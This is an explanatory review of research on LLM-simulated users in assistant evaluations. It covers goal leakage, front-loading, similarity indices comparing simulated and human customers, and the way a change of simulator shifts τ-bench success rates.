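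Guaranteed delivery creates a larger problem for a test with a hidden goal, because it helps assistants that never ask. Suppose Assistant B books the noisy restaurant upstairs, and the simulated diner says thank you and tries to leave. The tracker still lists the quiet room and the step-free access as unmentioned, so the diner mentions both. B books again and now meets all four requirements. Shim and colleagues can accept this because they are studying how assistants cope with impatient or rambling users, and a program could not fairly fail an assistant for missing a requirement it was never told. But in a test of which assistant asks good questions, the guarantee removes the difference between A's and B's results.

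### How much a leak matters

Goal leakage is a disclosure of the hidden goal that a real user would not have made, or would have made later. It can happen in four ways: the simulator states the answer outright, the conversation history that the evaluators supply already contains it, the user's opening messages state most of the goal, or the user reveals the rest in response to one vague question.

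The harm from a leak depends on which parts of the goal leak. In the restaurant example, Assistant A asks about everything and meets all four wishes, whatever the user's first message says. Assistant B asks nothing and happens to meet two of them, the start time and the price. Suppose B also meets any wish stated in the first message.

| Wishes in the first message | Assistant A | Assistant B | Difference |
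|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Start time and price | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Quiet room | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Quiet room and step-free access | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Leaking two wishes can make the assistants tie, just as leaking four can, but it does no damage if B would have met those two anyway. A simulated user can therefore spoil a test by leaking only a small part of its goal, if an assistant would not have guessed that part.

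### Titles in the replies and in the history

The most obvious leaks come from tests of recommendation systems, where the goal is often a single title. In iEvaLM, Wang and colleagues put the target title in the simulator's instructions four times and tell the simulator twice not to reveal it. The simulator needs the title to recognise a correct recommendation, but it can also repeat the title from its instructions.

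In *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) reran iEvaLM with ChatGPT and three specialised recommenders, KBRD, BARCOR and UniCRS. They found that the simulated user sometimes named the target film despite the ban. The target also leaked through the conversation history, which the simulator does not control. iEvaLM begins with part of a recorded conversation between two people, and in some recordings one of them has already mentioned the film, so a recommender can copy the title before the simulated user writes anything.

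Zhu and colleagues then left out every successful conversation with either kind of leak. The table shows recall before and after removing them, for the system's first recommendation and for its first fifty. They used only the film conversations from OpenDialKG.

| | ReDial, first 1 | ReDial, first 50 | OpenDialKG, first 1 | OpenDialKG, first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.033 → 0.011 | 0.575 → 0.451 | 0.269 → 0.086 | 0.603 → 0.367 |
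| BARCOR | 0.032 → 0.032 | 0.499 → 0.430 | 0.273 → 0.198 | 0.540 → 0.369 |
| UniCRS | 0.219 → 0.029 | 0.718 → 0.621 | 0.280 → 0.167 | 0.646 → 0.461 |
| ChatGPT | 0.220 → 0.044 | 0.816 → 0.641 | 0.425 → 0.127 | 0.941 → 0.912 |

With fifty recommendations, the scores fall by 3% to 39%. With one recommendation, ChatGPT's score falls by 80% on ReDial and 70% on OpenDialKG, while BARCOR's score on ReDial does not fall.

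Because the losses are so uneven, the order of the systems changes too. On ReDial, UniCRS was almost level with ChatGPT on first recommendations, but without the leaked cases it falls just below BARCOR. On OpenDialKG, ChatGPT drops from first place to third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, once the leaked cases are removed, ChatGPT still performs best and KBRD comes last. Their figures support this in most comparisons, except that ChatGPT falls on OpenDialKG and KBRD still scores above BARCOR with fifty recommendations on ReDial. Leaks that raised every score equally would not have affected a rank correlation, but these raised some scores more than others.

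The corrected scores are estimates. Suppose that 60 of 100 conversations succeed, 20 of them after the simulated user leaks the title. Leaving out those 20 gives 40 successes in 80 conversations, or 50%. If no titles had leaked, anywhere from none to all of the 20 might still have succeeded, so the true rate lies between 40% and 60%. The estimate is right only if those 20 would have succeeded as often as the rest. Films that people mention a lot may well be easier to guess, in which case the corrected score is too low.

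In the original experiment, ChatGPT's recall with ten recommendations on ReDial more than doubled, to 44%, when it could talk freely with the simulated user. In the rerun by Zhu and colleagues, recall in free conversation was 53.9%, and 27.1% without the leaked cases. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent benefit of conversation probably came from titles that the recommender should not have seen.

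The main source of leaks differed between the two data sets. On OpenDialKG, leaving out only the cases where the recorded history leaked the goal lowered the three specialised systems' recall with fifty recommendations by 21% to 30%. Leaving out only the cases where the simulator itself leaked the goal lowered it by 3% to 5%. On ReDial, ChatGPT's recall fell by 18% when the simulator's leaks were left out, but did not fall when the history's leaks were.

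Even without an explicit title, the recorded history revealed a lot about the user's goal. A very high share of the successful recommendations came in the first round, before the simulated user had replied, and the recommenders asked very few questions. Much of the test therefore measured how well they read the history rather than how well they conversed. A replay that starts from the user's opening message, like that of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, avoids most of this problem because it doesn't supply the later messages.

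Wang and colleagues wrote their instructions for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and a current model may follow the ban on titles more reliably. But any titles in a recording would remain, and the simulated user could still give a description that fits only one film. If its target is *Black Panther*, it can ask for the 2018 Marvel film about the king of Wakanda without breaking the rule. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still treats leakage as a critical challenge, including cases where simulators repeat items from the user's past word for word.

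### Most of the goal in the first messages

Most other tests have no title for the simulated user to reveal, and the usual leak is front-loading, in which the simulated user states requirements at the beginning that real users reveal later. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measure front-loading as the share of the user's words that fall in the first two messages. On 50 τ-bench tasks, that share was 32% for people and 43% for GPT-5-mini.

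This measure depends on conversation length. If a user's messages are all equally long, the first two contain 67% of the user's words in a conversation with three user messages and 25% in one with eight. A simulated user that finishes quickly, perhaps because the assistant made no mistakes, will seem to front-load information even if it only answered what the assistant asked. The measure also counts words of any kind, so a long greeting raises it, while a short message with three crucial constraints may not.

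A second measure counts strings that look like identifiers, such as email addresses and order numbers. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, wrote 4.8 of them per message, while people wrote 2.6. Assistants succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, even though extra identifiers should make their work easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the model's limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. The measure counts invented order numbers as well as correct ones, so a high count may mean that the simulated user is revealing too much or that it is making things up.

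In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, needs three messages, compared with eight for a human participant. Both open in almost the same way, and the assistant asks each for a name, a postcode and an order number. The participant types "Daiki Johnson 80273", gets an error, tries a username, and later says "I am not sure" when the assistant asks which order it is. GPT-4o gives the name and postcode in a full sentence and adds that it does not remember the order number. After the assistant finds the order, GPT-4o confirms the item, the order and a refund through PayPal in one message.

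Zhou, Sun and colleagues use this pair to show that people give information in smaller portions. It does show that, particularly in the last message, where GPT-4o settles three points at once. But both customers gave the same name and postcode at the same stage, and only the human's attempt failed. That error caused some of the five extra messages, and would have done so with any user.

A more capable model does not necessarily leak less. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine front-loading, identifiers, message length and the length of the opening into a score for how closely a simulator's handling of information matches that of people. Different groups of people score 97.9 out of 100 when compared with each other. GPT-4o scores 84.4 and the newer GPT-5 scores 73.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores highest among the leading models they compare, at 88.9.

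### One vague question

A simulated user can also hold back at first and then reveal everything at the slightest prompt. Suppose a third assistant never asks about noise, access, time or price, but ends every first reply with "Is there anything else I should know?" If the simulated diner then lists all four requirements, this assistant scores four out of four and beats one that asks precise questions about three of them but forgets the fourth. A developer might conclude that assistants only need to ask the stock question.

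Some real diners would answer this question with "yes, my mother uses a wheelchair", so a simulated user who says this isn't leaking its goal. Few diners would also state their budget and noise preference. Leakage here depends on how people respond to the same question, so evaluators can't identify it from the simulator's messages alone. Counting the words in the first two messages doesn't help much either, because the simulator may reveal many details at once in the third.

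The iEvaLM instructions make this kind of leak part of the test, because they require the simulator to describe the target whenever the system asks about preferences, however general the question, or makes a wrong recommendation. A system can therefore get a clue after each of its first four failed attempts without asking any questions. This would reward recommenders for proposing items far more often than they ask questions, which is the behaviour Zhu and colleagues observed.

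### Keeping the answer from the simulator

The simplest remedy is a firmer instruction, but it does not work very well. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) takes it as established that an instruction to conceal an answer cannot prevent cheating while the answer is in the prompt. Instructions also only partly reduce front-loading. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, the share of words in its first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, less than half of the way to the human figure of 32%. Their index of overall similarity to people also fell, from 70.9 to 64.6, but the request for gradual disclosure may not be the cause, because the same prompt also asked for varied tone, uncertainty, pushback and frustration.

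Withholding the answer from the simulator is more reliable. Zhu and colleagues built a variant, SimpleUserSim, that is given only the target's attributes, such as its genre or director, and receives the title only when a recommendation succeeds. It has separate prompts for small talk, answering questions and reacting to recommendations. On ReDial, leaks accounted for 7% to 18% of recall at fifty recommendations with the original simulator, but at most 0.3% with SimpleUserSim.

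Some titles still leaked because the language model can draw on information about films beyond its instructions. When asked for its favourite director, a simulated user may list that director's best-known works, which may include the target. With ChatGPT on OpenDialKG, excluding such cases lowered recall for the first recommendation by 9%. SimpleUserSim also cannot prevent leaks from titles in the recorded history.

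Hiding the title also leaves the conversation a guessing game, because the simulated user still wants one particular film and describes it until the system identifies it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) had already compared earlier fixed-target simulators to players in such a game.

*Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) proposes removing the target. Its target-free simulator instead receives a real person's past reviews, bases what it says on the tastes they express, and judges each recommendation as it comes. The evaluators keep a list of items that this person rated highly and count how many the system recommends.

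With a fixed target, a recommender can succeed by matching a description to a title, and it may learn almost nothing else about the person's taste. It needs to learn more about their taste to find several films they liked.

The simulator now has to judge for itself which films this person would like. Its mistakes can affect the score, because wrong feedback will send the recommender in the wrong direction. The method also needs people who have written enough reviews. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* summarises users' histories before passing them to the simulator. This reduces the risk that the simulator repeats an item from a user's history, but a summary loses details that distinguish users.

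*Interplay* (2026) reports that a simulator can accept suitable films and reject others at a high rate without knowing the target. The experiment used recorded conversations, so the recommender's messages were already fixed. The result is therefore evidence about the simulator's judgment, but it is little evidence of how much the simulator would reveal to a recommender that asks its own questions.

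Target-free simulation suits questions of taste, where a person can recognise a good answer without having thought of it beforehand. But a customer who wants to return an air purifier has to know which product to return and where the refund should go. For such tasks, the simulator needs the goal, and the evaluators have to control when the simulator reveals it.

### Releasing the goal piece by piece

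Under gated disclosure, the simulated user reveals part of its goal only after a condition is met, usually that the assistant asks a relevant question. According to Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects tests of companion assistants.

Shim and colleagues split the user's goal into pieces and track which ones the simulated user has stated, to make sure it states them all. The same method could also keep the user from revealing pieces too early. An evaluator could leave the pieces out of the simulator's prompt and add each one only when the assistant asks about it. A simulated diner whose prompt does not yet contain the budget cannot mention it, however cooperative the model is.

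The evaluator then has to decide which questions open which gate. "Will everyone be comfortable with stairs?" should clearly reveal the need for step-free access, but "Any special requirements?" is a less clear case. If the gate is strict, the simulated diner answers no, which is false and which few wheelchair users would say, but if it is lenient, vague questions can draw out the need again. If a language model makes this decision for each question, its errors affect the score, and an assistant that phrases its questions unusually may score lower as a result.

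Gates can also make simulated users more secretive than real ones. A diner who needs step-free access has probably learned to mention it when booking, but may never think to mention noise. A realistic simulation would include each detail in the first message as often as real people do. If six in ten such diners state the access requirement there, it should appear there in six out of ten runs. Estimating these shares requires recorded human conversations, so gating does not remove the need for the expensive data that simulation is supposed to replace.

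*Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* takes a simpler approach, with rules for each answer. The simulated user must include all relevant details when answering the system's question, which prevents evasive answers, and must stay within the topic the system raised, which limits leaks. But the model may not follow these instructions, and most people wouldn't type such a detailed answer to every question.

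### When the simulated user says too little

Evaluators who focus on preventing leaks can end up with a simulator that withholds what a real user would have said. Like leaking, this narrows the gap between good and bad assistants. If the simulated diner does not mention step-free access even when Assistant A asks about it, A has no reason to avoid stairs and may score three instead of four. If the diner also says nothing about noise, A may score two, the same as B, which never asked, and the test fails as badly as it does when the user states all four wishes in the first message.

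When a program grades the result, it is especially unfair to the assistant if the simulated user withholds information. If the final database state that τ-bench expects includes a refund through PayPal and the simulated customer never mentions PayPal, the assistant can pass only by guessing correctly. Evaluators who read only the pass rate will blame the assistant.

A simulated user can withhold information while seeming to give an ordinary answer. In a second version of iEvaLM, Wang and colleagues use fixed replies instead of free conversation. When the system asks about an attribute that the data set does not list for the target, the simulated user replies that it has no information about it. But a film may well have a memorable soundtrack that nobody entered in the data, and a person who wanted that film could have talked about it. The simulated user cannot, so the system gets no useful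 information from what may have been a sensible question.

Some withholding is realistic. The human customer in the air purifier task did not know which order to choose, and real users send half-finished messages or leave out facts that seem obvious to them. An evaluator can make the task harder by including this behaviour and still give the assistant a fair chance, as long as the missing information remains available. When Shim and colleagues simulate careless typing, a message may break off at "I want to res", and the tracker marks the missing part as unsent so that the user still has to communicate it later.

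## Do simulated users behave like real users?

A simulated user that keeps its goal and reveals it at the right pace can still behave unlike a real user. It may write in paragraphs, thank the assistant for every answer or help it recover from mistakes. An assistant that scores well with such a user may do worse with real users who don't do these things. The most direct check is to give people and simulated users the same tasks with the same assistant and compare what they write.

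### 451 people in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, the customer-service test. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. Participants read the customer's goal and character in a side panel, chatted with the assistant, typed a stop command when they thought the task was over, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations.

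Then 31 language models played the same customers. Eighteen were proprietary, nine had open weights, and four were models trained specifically to simulate users or write like people. The assistant was always GPT-5.2, so differences between the human and simulated customers cannot come from using different assistants.

The researchers had three human groups, so they could also compare the groups with one another. Any two groups of people differ somewhat, so a realistic target for a simulator is the score one human group gets when compared with another, rather than a perfect match.

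### How the index works

The comparison starts from counts of features in the users' messages, which fall into four dimensions. Communication style ($D_1$) covers features such as message length and politeness. Information pattern ($D_2$) covers how much users disclose and how early, including front-loading. Clarification ($D_3$) covers expressions of doubt and certainty, questions and pushback, and error reaction ($D_4$) covers emotional words, accusations and changes of strategy. If a feature has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, its similarity is

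$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

A feature's similarity is 100 when the two values are equal and 0 when only one of them is zero. Each dimension's score is the average similarity of its features.

Two more scores enter the index. Outcome calibration depends on the gap $G$ between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over tasks of different difficulty. The ratings score $R$ measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match those of the participants. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six:

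$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - G) + R}{6}$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcome | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
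| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall. No simulator came close to people on this dimension. The best was Qwen3-235B with 60.8.

Some of that gap probably has little effect on the assistant. One of the eight style features is the share of messages that contain a long dash, which language models use far more often than people do. Dashes are unlikely to change how an assistant responds, but they count as much towards the style score as politeness does. Dou and colleagues found that describing a user's writing style alone did little to bring simulated ratings closer to human ones. In maths tutoring, describing how the person interacts, such as whether they ask for clarification and how they give feedback, helped most. A simulator could therefore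 gain several points on the index without becoming a better test.

The similarity formula also doesn't distinguish between doing something too often and doing it too rarely. A simulator that expresses doubt twice as often as people do gets 67 on that feature, and so does one that expresses it half as often. The same score can therefore mean that an assistant faces customers who seem unsure of everything or customers who rarely express doubt.

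### What GPT-4o does differently

The counts used to calculate the index are easier to interpret than the index itself. The table shows the averages of four of these counts for GPT-4o and for people. The last column applies the similarity formula to those averages.

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
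| contain a polite word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty, as in "maybe" or "not sure" | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| change strategy, as in "instead" or "on second thought" | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Almost three in ten human messages contain three words or fewer. An assistant has to work out what a reply such as "no" or a bare surname refers to, and it gets almost no practice at this when GPT-4o plays the user. Simulated customers also make the assistant's work easier when a search fails, because they often suggest another way to find the order, such as a different email address. Some human participants instead called the situation ridiculous and asked why the assistant couldn't just waive the fee. The assistant then has to find the next step itself while dealing with an annoyed customer.

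Much of the uncertainty GPT-4o expresses is theatrical and may not make the assistant's task harder. In one task, a customer called Liam Thomas wants to exchange a luggage set for the same set in red. The human participant asks once whether this is possible, then types the name and postcode. In the same role, GPT-4o writes that it might be "cursed with bad luck today", that its fingers are crossed, and that it desperately hopes the next email address will work, but it still supplies everything the assistant needs. τ-bench instructions can include a personality as well as a goal, so GPT-4o may be exaggerating a personality it was given rather than adding the doubt itself.

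Other simulators, by contrast, sound more certain than real users. UserLM-8b expresses uncertainty in only 3.0% of its messages and uses words of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. It also sometimes switches roles and introduces itself as a customer service agent.

### Longer messages and unrequested code

The difference in message length is even larger in tutoring. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play students and writers whose real conversations they had recorded. When the prompt contained the task but no guidance on style, GPT-4o's messages to the maths tutor averaged 87.6 words, compared with 15.5 for real students.

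| | Tutoring: words per message | Tutoring: turns | Documents: words per message | Documents: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on style | 87.6 | 5.8 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
| Reasoning before each message | 89.5 | 7.3 | 123.9 | 8.8 |
| Reasoning and a length range | 21.4 | 9.7 | 30.5 | 11.9 |
| Reasoning and the best user profile | 23.5 | 8.2 | 58.2 | 7.1 |
| People | 15.5 | 7.8 | 32.6 | 6.9 |

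When a real student writes one short line, a good tutor has to find out where the student's thinking goes wrong. A simulated student who writes 88 words tends to spell out its whole line of thought, which removes that part of the tutor's job by showing exactly where the error is.

A length limit corrects the length of the simulator's messages, but the simulator still writes more in total than real users do. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 120 words per tutoring conversation for a real student, 510 for GPT-4o without guidance and 210 for GPT-4o with a length range. With the limit, GPT-4o wrote shorter messages but more of them. In document writing, its messages became slightly shorter than people's, but it needed 11.9 turns, compared with 6.9 for people.

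Simulated users can do part of the assistant's work when the task is to build software. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that one of their simulators, which runs on GPT-5.6 Terra and receives a profile of the original user, included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. When the crosshair failed to change colour, the real gamer who wanted a crosshair program wrote that it was "not updating" and described what was on the screen. In the replay, the simulated gamer named the faulty file, explained the programming error and told the assistant which calls to fix.

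The set-up may have contributed to this. The simulator can read the text files in the workspace, including the program's source code, which a gamer without coding experience would never open. A simulator that saw only the screen would have less opportunity to debug, but it would also be worse at checking the assistant's claims.

### Do better models make better users?

More capable models follow instructions better, but they aren't always better at playing a customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their index with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and found a reliable relationship only among OpenAI's models, whose index scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Among Anthropic's, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus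 4 scored 59.2.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulators of users. In one of their tests, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user would be unlikely to answer their own question. When playing the user, GPT-4o resisted answering in only 39% of cases, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini resisted in 80%. Developers train these models to answer whatever they are asked, and that training can override an instruction to play the user.

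Naous and colleagues base their conclusion on a few pairs of models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, and the rise among OpenAI's models in the larger comparison contradicts it as a general rule. The evidence supports the weaker claim that an evaluator can't rely on a model's rank as an assistant to choose a simulator.

Most of these models are old, and none of the 31 dates from after mid-2026. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) tested newer ones on RealUserSim, a benchmark that compares simulated conversations with human ones. GPT-5.5 scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the user's persona. But Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model overall, scored only 69.5 for how information flows through the conversation and 72.5 for pacing. Models seem better at imitating who the user is than how the user goes about getting help.

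### Describing the person

Dou and colleagues tried to make simulated users behave more like real ones by giving the simulator a detailed profile. They had GPT-4o list the differences between real and simulated conversations, then turned these into more than 25 attributes of writing and interaction, such as grammar, message length and how thoroughly the person answers questions. They then used a model to fill in the attributes for each recorded user. In both tutoring and document writing, simulators with profiles wrote messages that were harder to tell from human ones, and their ratings of assistants were closer to people's ratings.

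More detail did not always help. As the researchers added more parts to the profile, the simulator followed the descriptions of interaction style less closely, apparently because it had too many instructions to satisfy at once. Even with a profile, it often failed to reproduce the sentence fragments and grammatical errors of people writing documents, or the way students write mathematical notation.

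The profiles come from the same conversations the simulator is supposed to resemble, which gives it an advantage that a developer may not have in practice. Even the limits on message length come from the shortest and longest messages the person wrote. The results therefore show that a model can partly imitate a person from a description of that person's conversation, but not that it can predict how someone new would behave with a new assistant.

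### Asking for a less cooperative user

An easier remedy is to tell the simulator what it is doing wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this in the GPT-5-mini prompt that slightly reduced front-loading. They based the prompt on their own findings and tested it on 50 of their tasks. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the table shows some of the changes behind the drop.

| Share of the user's messages with | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
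|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Clarifying questions | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Long dashes | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of strategy | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

GPT-5-mini became less polite, as intended. But the instruction to show more uncertainty raised its uncertainty from near the human level to twice that level. Emotional words became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. The score for error reactions dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, and the assistant's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

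Part of this drop reflects how the index treats rare features. Emotional words went from 1.3% of messages to 0.7%, or about one message fewer in 170, but the formula lowers that feature's similarity from 100 to 70, which takes ten points off the whole dimension. The shift in uncertainty is more substantial, since an assistant would receive twice as many hesitant messages. The result shows that correcting a simulator's known faults one by one can create new ones, though, as the researchers point out, one prompt on 50 tasks doesn't prove that prompting cannot work.

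*RealUserSim* (2026) may explain why. According to Phan and colleagues, it documents that models exaggerate behaviour they are instructed to show, and that some exaggerate more than others. The same prompt may make one model slightly impatient and another extremely impatient.

Other researchers therefore specify difficult behaviour more carefully. Shim and colleagues, for instance, make sure their impatient and rambling users still tell the assistant everything it needs. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) search automatically for behaviour that seems human, without changing the task. Phan and colleagues report that assistants trained on the resulting conversations became more robust.

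That result supports using difficult simulated users to train assistants. Whether they represent real users needs a further check, because making every customer impatient leaves out as much variation as making every customer polite. To estimate how an assistant will do with its actual customers, an evaluator has to know how common each behaviour is among them. About 15% of human messages in the τ-bench conversations were polite, so a simulator that is never polite would also misrepresent those users.

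### Training on what people wrote

Researchers can train a model on the user's side of real conversations instead of asking an assistant model to stop behaving like an assistant. Naous and colleagues built UserLM-8b this way from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations with people around the world. After removing near-duplicates, they trained on about 344,000 conversations. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. The model learned to predict each user message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would stop. The researchers started from a base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, and this worked better than starting from an assistant model.

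UserLM-8b resembled people more closely than GPT-4o on each measure that had a human reference. When its opening messages were compared in pairs, 94.6% of the words were unique, against 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o. A detector of machine-written text rated its messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. It was also far better at ending a conversation where the real user had ended it. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises stopping too early or too late, it scored 63.5 and GPT-4o scored 1.4.

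When Naous and colleagues used another model to simulate people with coding and maths problems, GPT-4o scored 57.4 as the assistant, compared with 74.6 when it also played the user. They consider the lower score more realistic. That is plausible, but no people worked on the same problems for comparison, and a confused simulated user would also lower the assistant's score.

Some of UserLM-8b's human habits cause problems in a test with a hidden goal. It added requirements that weren't in its instructions, such as that a function be called "rabbit" or avoid certain built-in commands. It scored 43.8% on the researchers' measure of added requirements, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real users often add requirements too, but if a program checks the result against the original goal, an assistant may fail because it met the new requirement.

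This also helps explain why UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, well below the general-purpose GPT-4o. A τ-bench customer must keep track of names, order numbers, conditions and a character, while UserLM-8b was trained on summaries that deliberately left out such details.

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that copying users' wording misses the inner state that produces it. Their model first describes the user's state, such as a stance or emotion towards a news post, and then writes the response. Training rewards HumanLM when another model judges the described state consistent with what the real person wrote. The idea is sensible, but the version trained on opinions came last of all 31 simulators on τ-bench, with an index of 46.9 and only 19.5 for its handling of information. Learning to simulate opinions on news is poor preparation for simulating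 a customer who wants to change a flight, so this result is better evidence about transfer between tasks than about the method.

MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues developed at Meta, combines several of these ideas in a nine-billion-parameter model. It first learns to predict human messages. It then learns to produce a private thought before it writes, by training on conversations in which users reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for 13 behaviours found in those reports, such as judging by criteria the user never stated, gradually raising the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. The reward depends on whether the behaviour appears at a natural moment and fits the facts of the case.

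MIMESIS scored 94.0 overall on RealUserSim, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. The largest gains were in the flow of information and pacing. Phan and colleagues report that MIMESIS also outscored the newest general-purpose models on the User-Sim Index, for which they give the human score as 91.8 rather than 92.7. On the SOUL-Index, a broader benchmark, MIMESIS led by only 65.7 to 64.9, and it was trained partly on tasks from the same suite.

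MIMESIS did worse in an outside test by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, coming last overall among six simulators compared on 351 real sessions. As a group, its simulated users resembled real ones fairly well, scoring 82, and only one simulator scored higher. But it scored 61 for staying true to the particular person it represented, and the next lowest score was 74. It may have been at a disadvantage, since it received only a goal and the assistant's text and could not inspect the files the assistant produced. In both papers, the researchers' own simulator ranked first. No trained user model has yet beaten the alternatives across tests by different teams.

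### What the counts miss

Word lists measure behaviour crudely. They count "Maybe I'm cursed" as uncertainty, although the customer is complaining, and a sarcastic "thanks a lot" as politeness. Zhou, Sun and colleagues checked the finding on style with a separate model that classifies text as formal or informal. It labelled 70% of the simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of those written by people, so the difference does not depend on dashes or polite phrases alone.

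The scores for error reaction are the least certain. The researchers counted emotional words, accusations and changes of strategy in all messages, without checking whether the assistant had just made a mistake, so a customer who asks for a blue shirt "instead" of a red one counts as changing strategy. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues come closer to measuring a reaction by identifying the assistant's technical errors and comparing how often the user's next message is negative after turns with and without an error. This method still misses errors that leave no technical trace, such as a polite answer to the wrong question.

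### When the people are acting too

The human participants in the τ-bench comparison were also playing assigned roles, with no air purifier to return and no money at stake. Some of their messages may be short because they were paid workers who wanted to finish quickly, whereas a customer about to lose a refund might write more and stay angry longer. The screening may also have made them more cooperative, because it required a reasonable effort to complete the task, and real customers sometimes give up. It also rejected six of the 40 conversations that a researcher had judged acceptable. It is unknown how much all this shifts the human figures, or in which direction.

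Dou and colleagues report that people given a random problem or topic tend to have shallow, generic conversations. In their study, they therefore let participants choose a maths problem that interested them or a document they might want to write, and had the writers answer at least six questions about the document beforehand. The participants were still paid workers, but at least some of the preferences they expressed were their own.

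WildChat and the 351 sessions of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues come from people doing their own tasks. The 348 people in those sessions inspected the results because they meant to use them, which gives a better picture of how users react to real successes and failures. However, in both datasets a model has to infer the users' goals from the conversation. In τ-bench, the goal is known exactly and people and simulators face the same task, but the people are pursuing a goal they were assigned.

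Both kinds of study find that simulated users are too helpful, as customers in one and as fellow programmers in the other, but their results differ on conversation length. Without guidance on style, GPT-4o ended its tutoring conversations after fewer turns than the real students, while the GPT-5.6 Terra simulator wrote more messages than the people whose software projects it replayed. An instruction to keep the conversation going would therefore make the simulated student more realistic but the simulated software user less realistic.

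## Do success rates with simulated users match success rates with people?

An overly polite simulated customer does little harm if the assistant succeeds with it as often as with real customers. Two studies measured how closely these success rates match, called outcome calibration, on τ-bench, where a program decides whether the assistant passed. A third study compared simulated patients with members of the public who asked an assistant for medical advice.

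### Changing only the simulator

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench with GPT-4o as the assistant and four models as the customer. They repeated each test three times.

| Simulated customer | Success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
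| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

A developer who switched the simulated customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 between two tests could mistake the nine-point increase for an improvement in the assistant. With only three runs per model, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Seshadri and colleagues also point out that newer models may have seen the tasks in training, so the higher rate may not come from Sonnet 4.5's greater ability.

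The spread is wider with newer models. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant and had seven models play the user in 375 tasks. Averaged over four domains, success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In retail it ranged from 58.8% with GPT-5.4-mini to 88.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a gap too large to be chance on 114 tasks. In banking it ranged only from 41.2% to 45.8%. Evaluators can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount for each simulator, because the same simulator can produce relatively high success rates in one domain and low ones in another. With GPT-4.1-mini as the user, the assistant's success rate was within two points of its highest in telecom but 17 points below its highest in retail.

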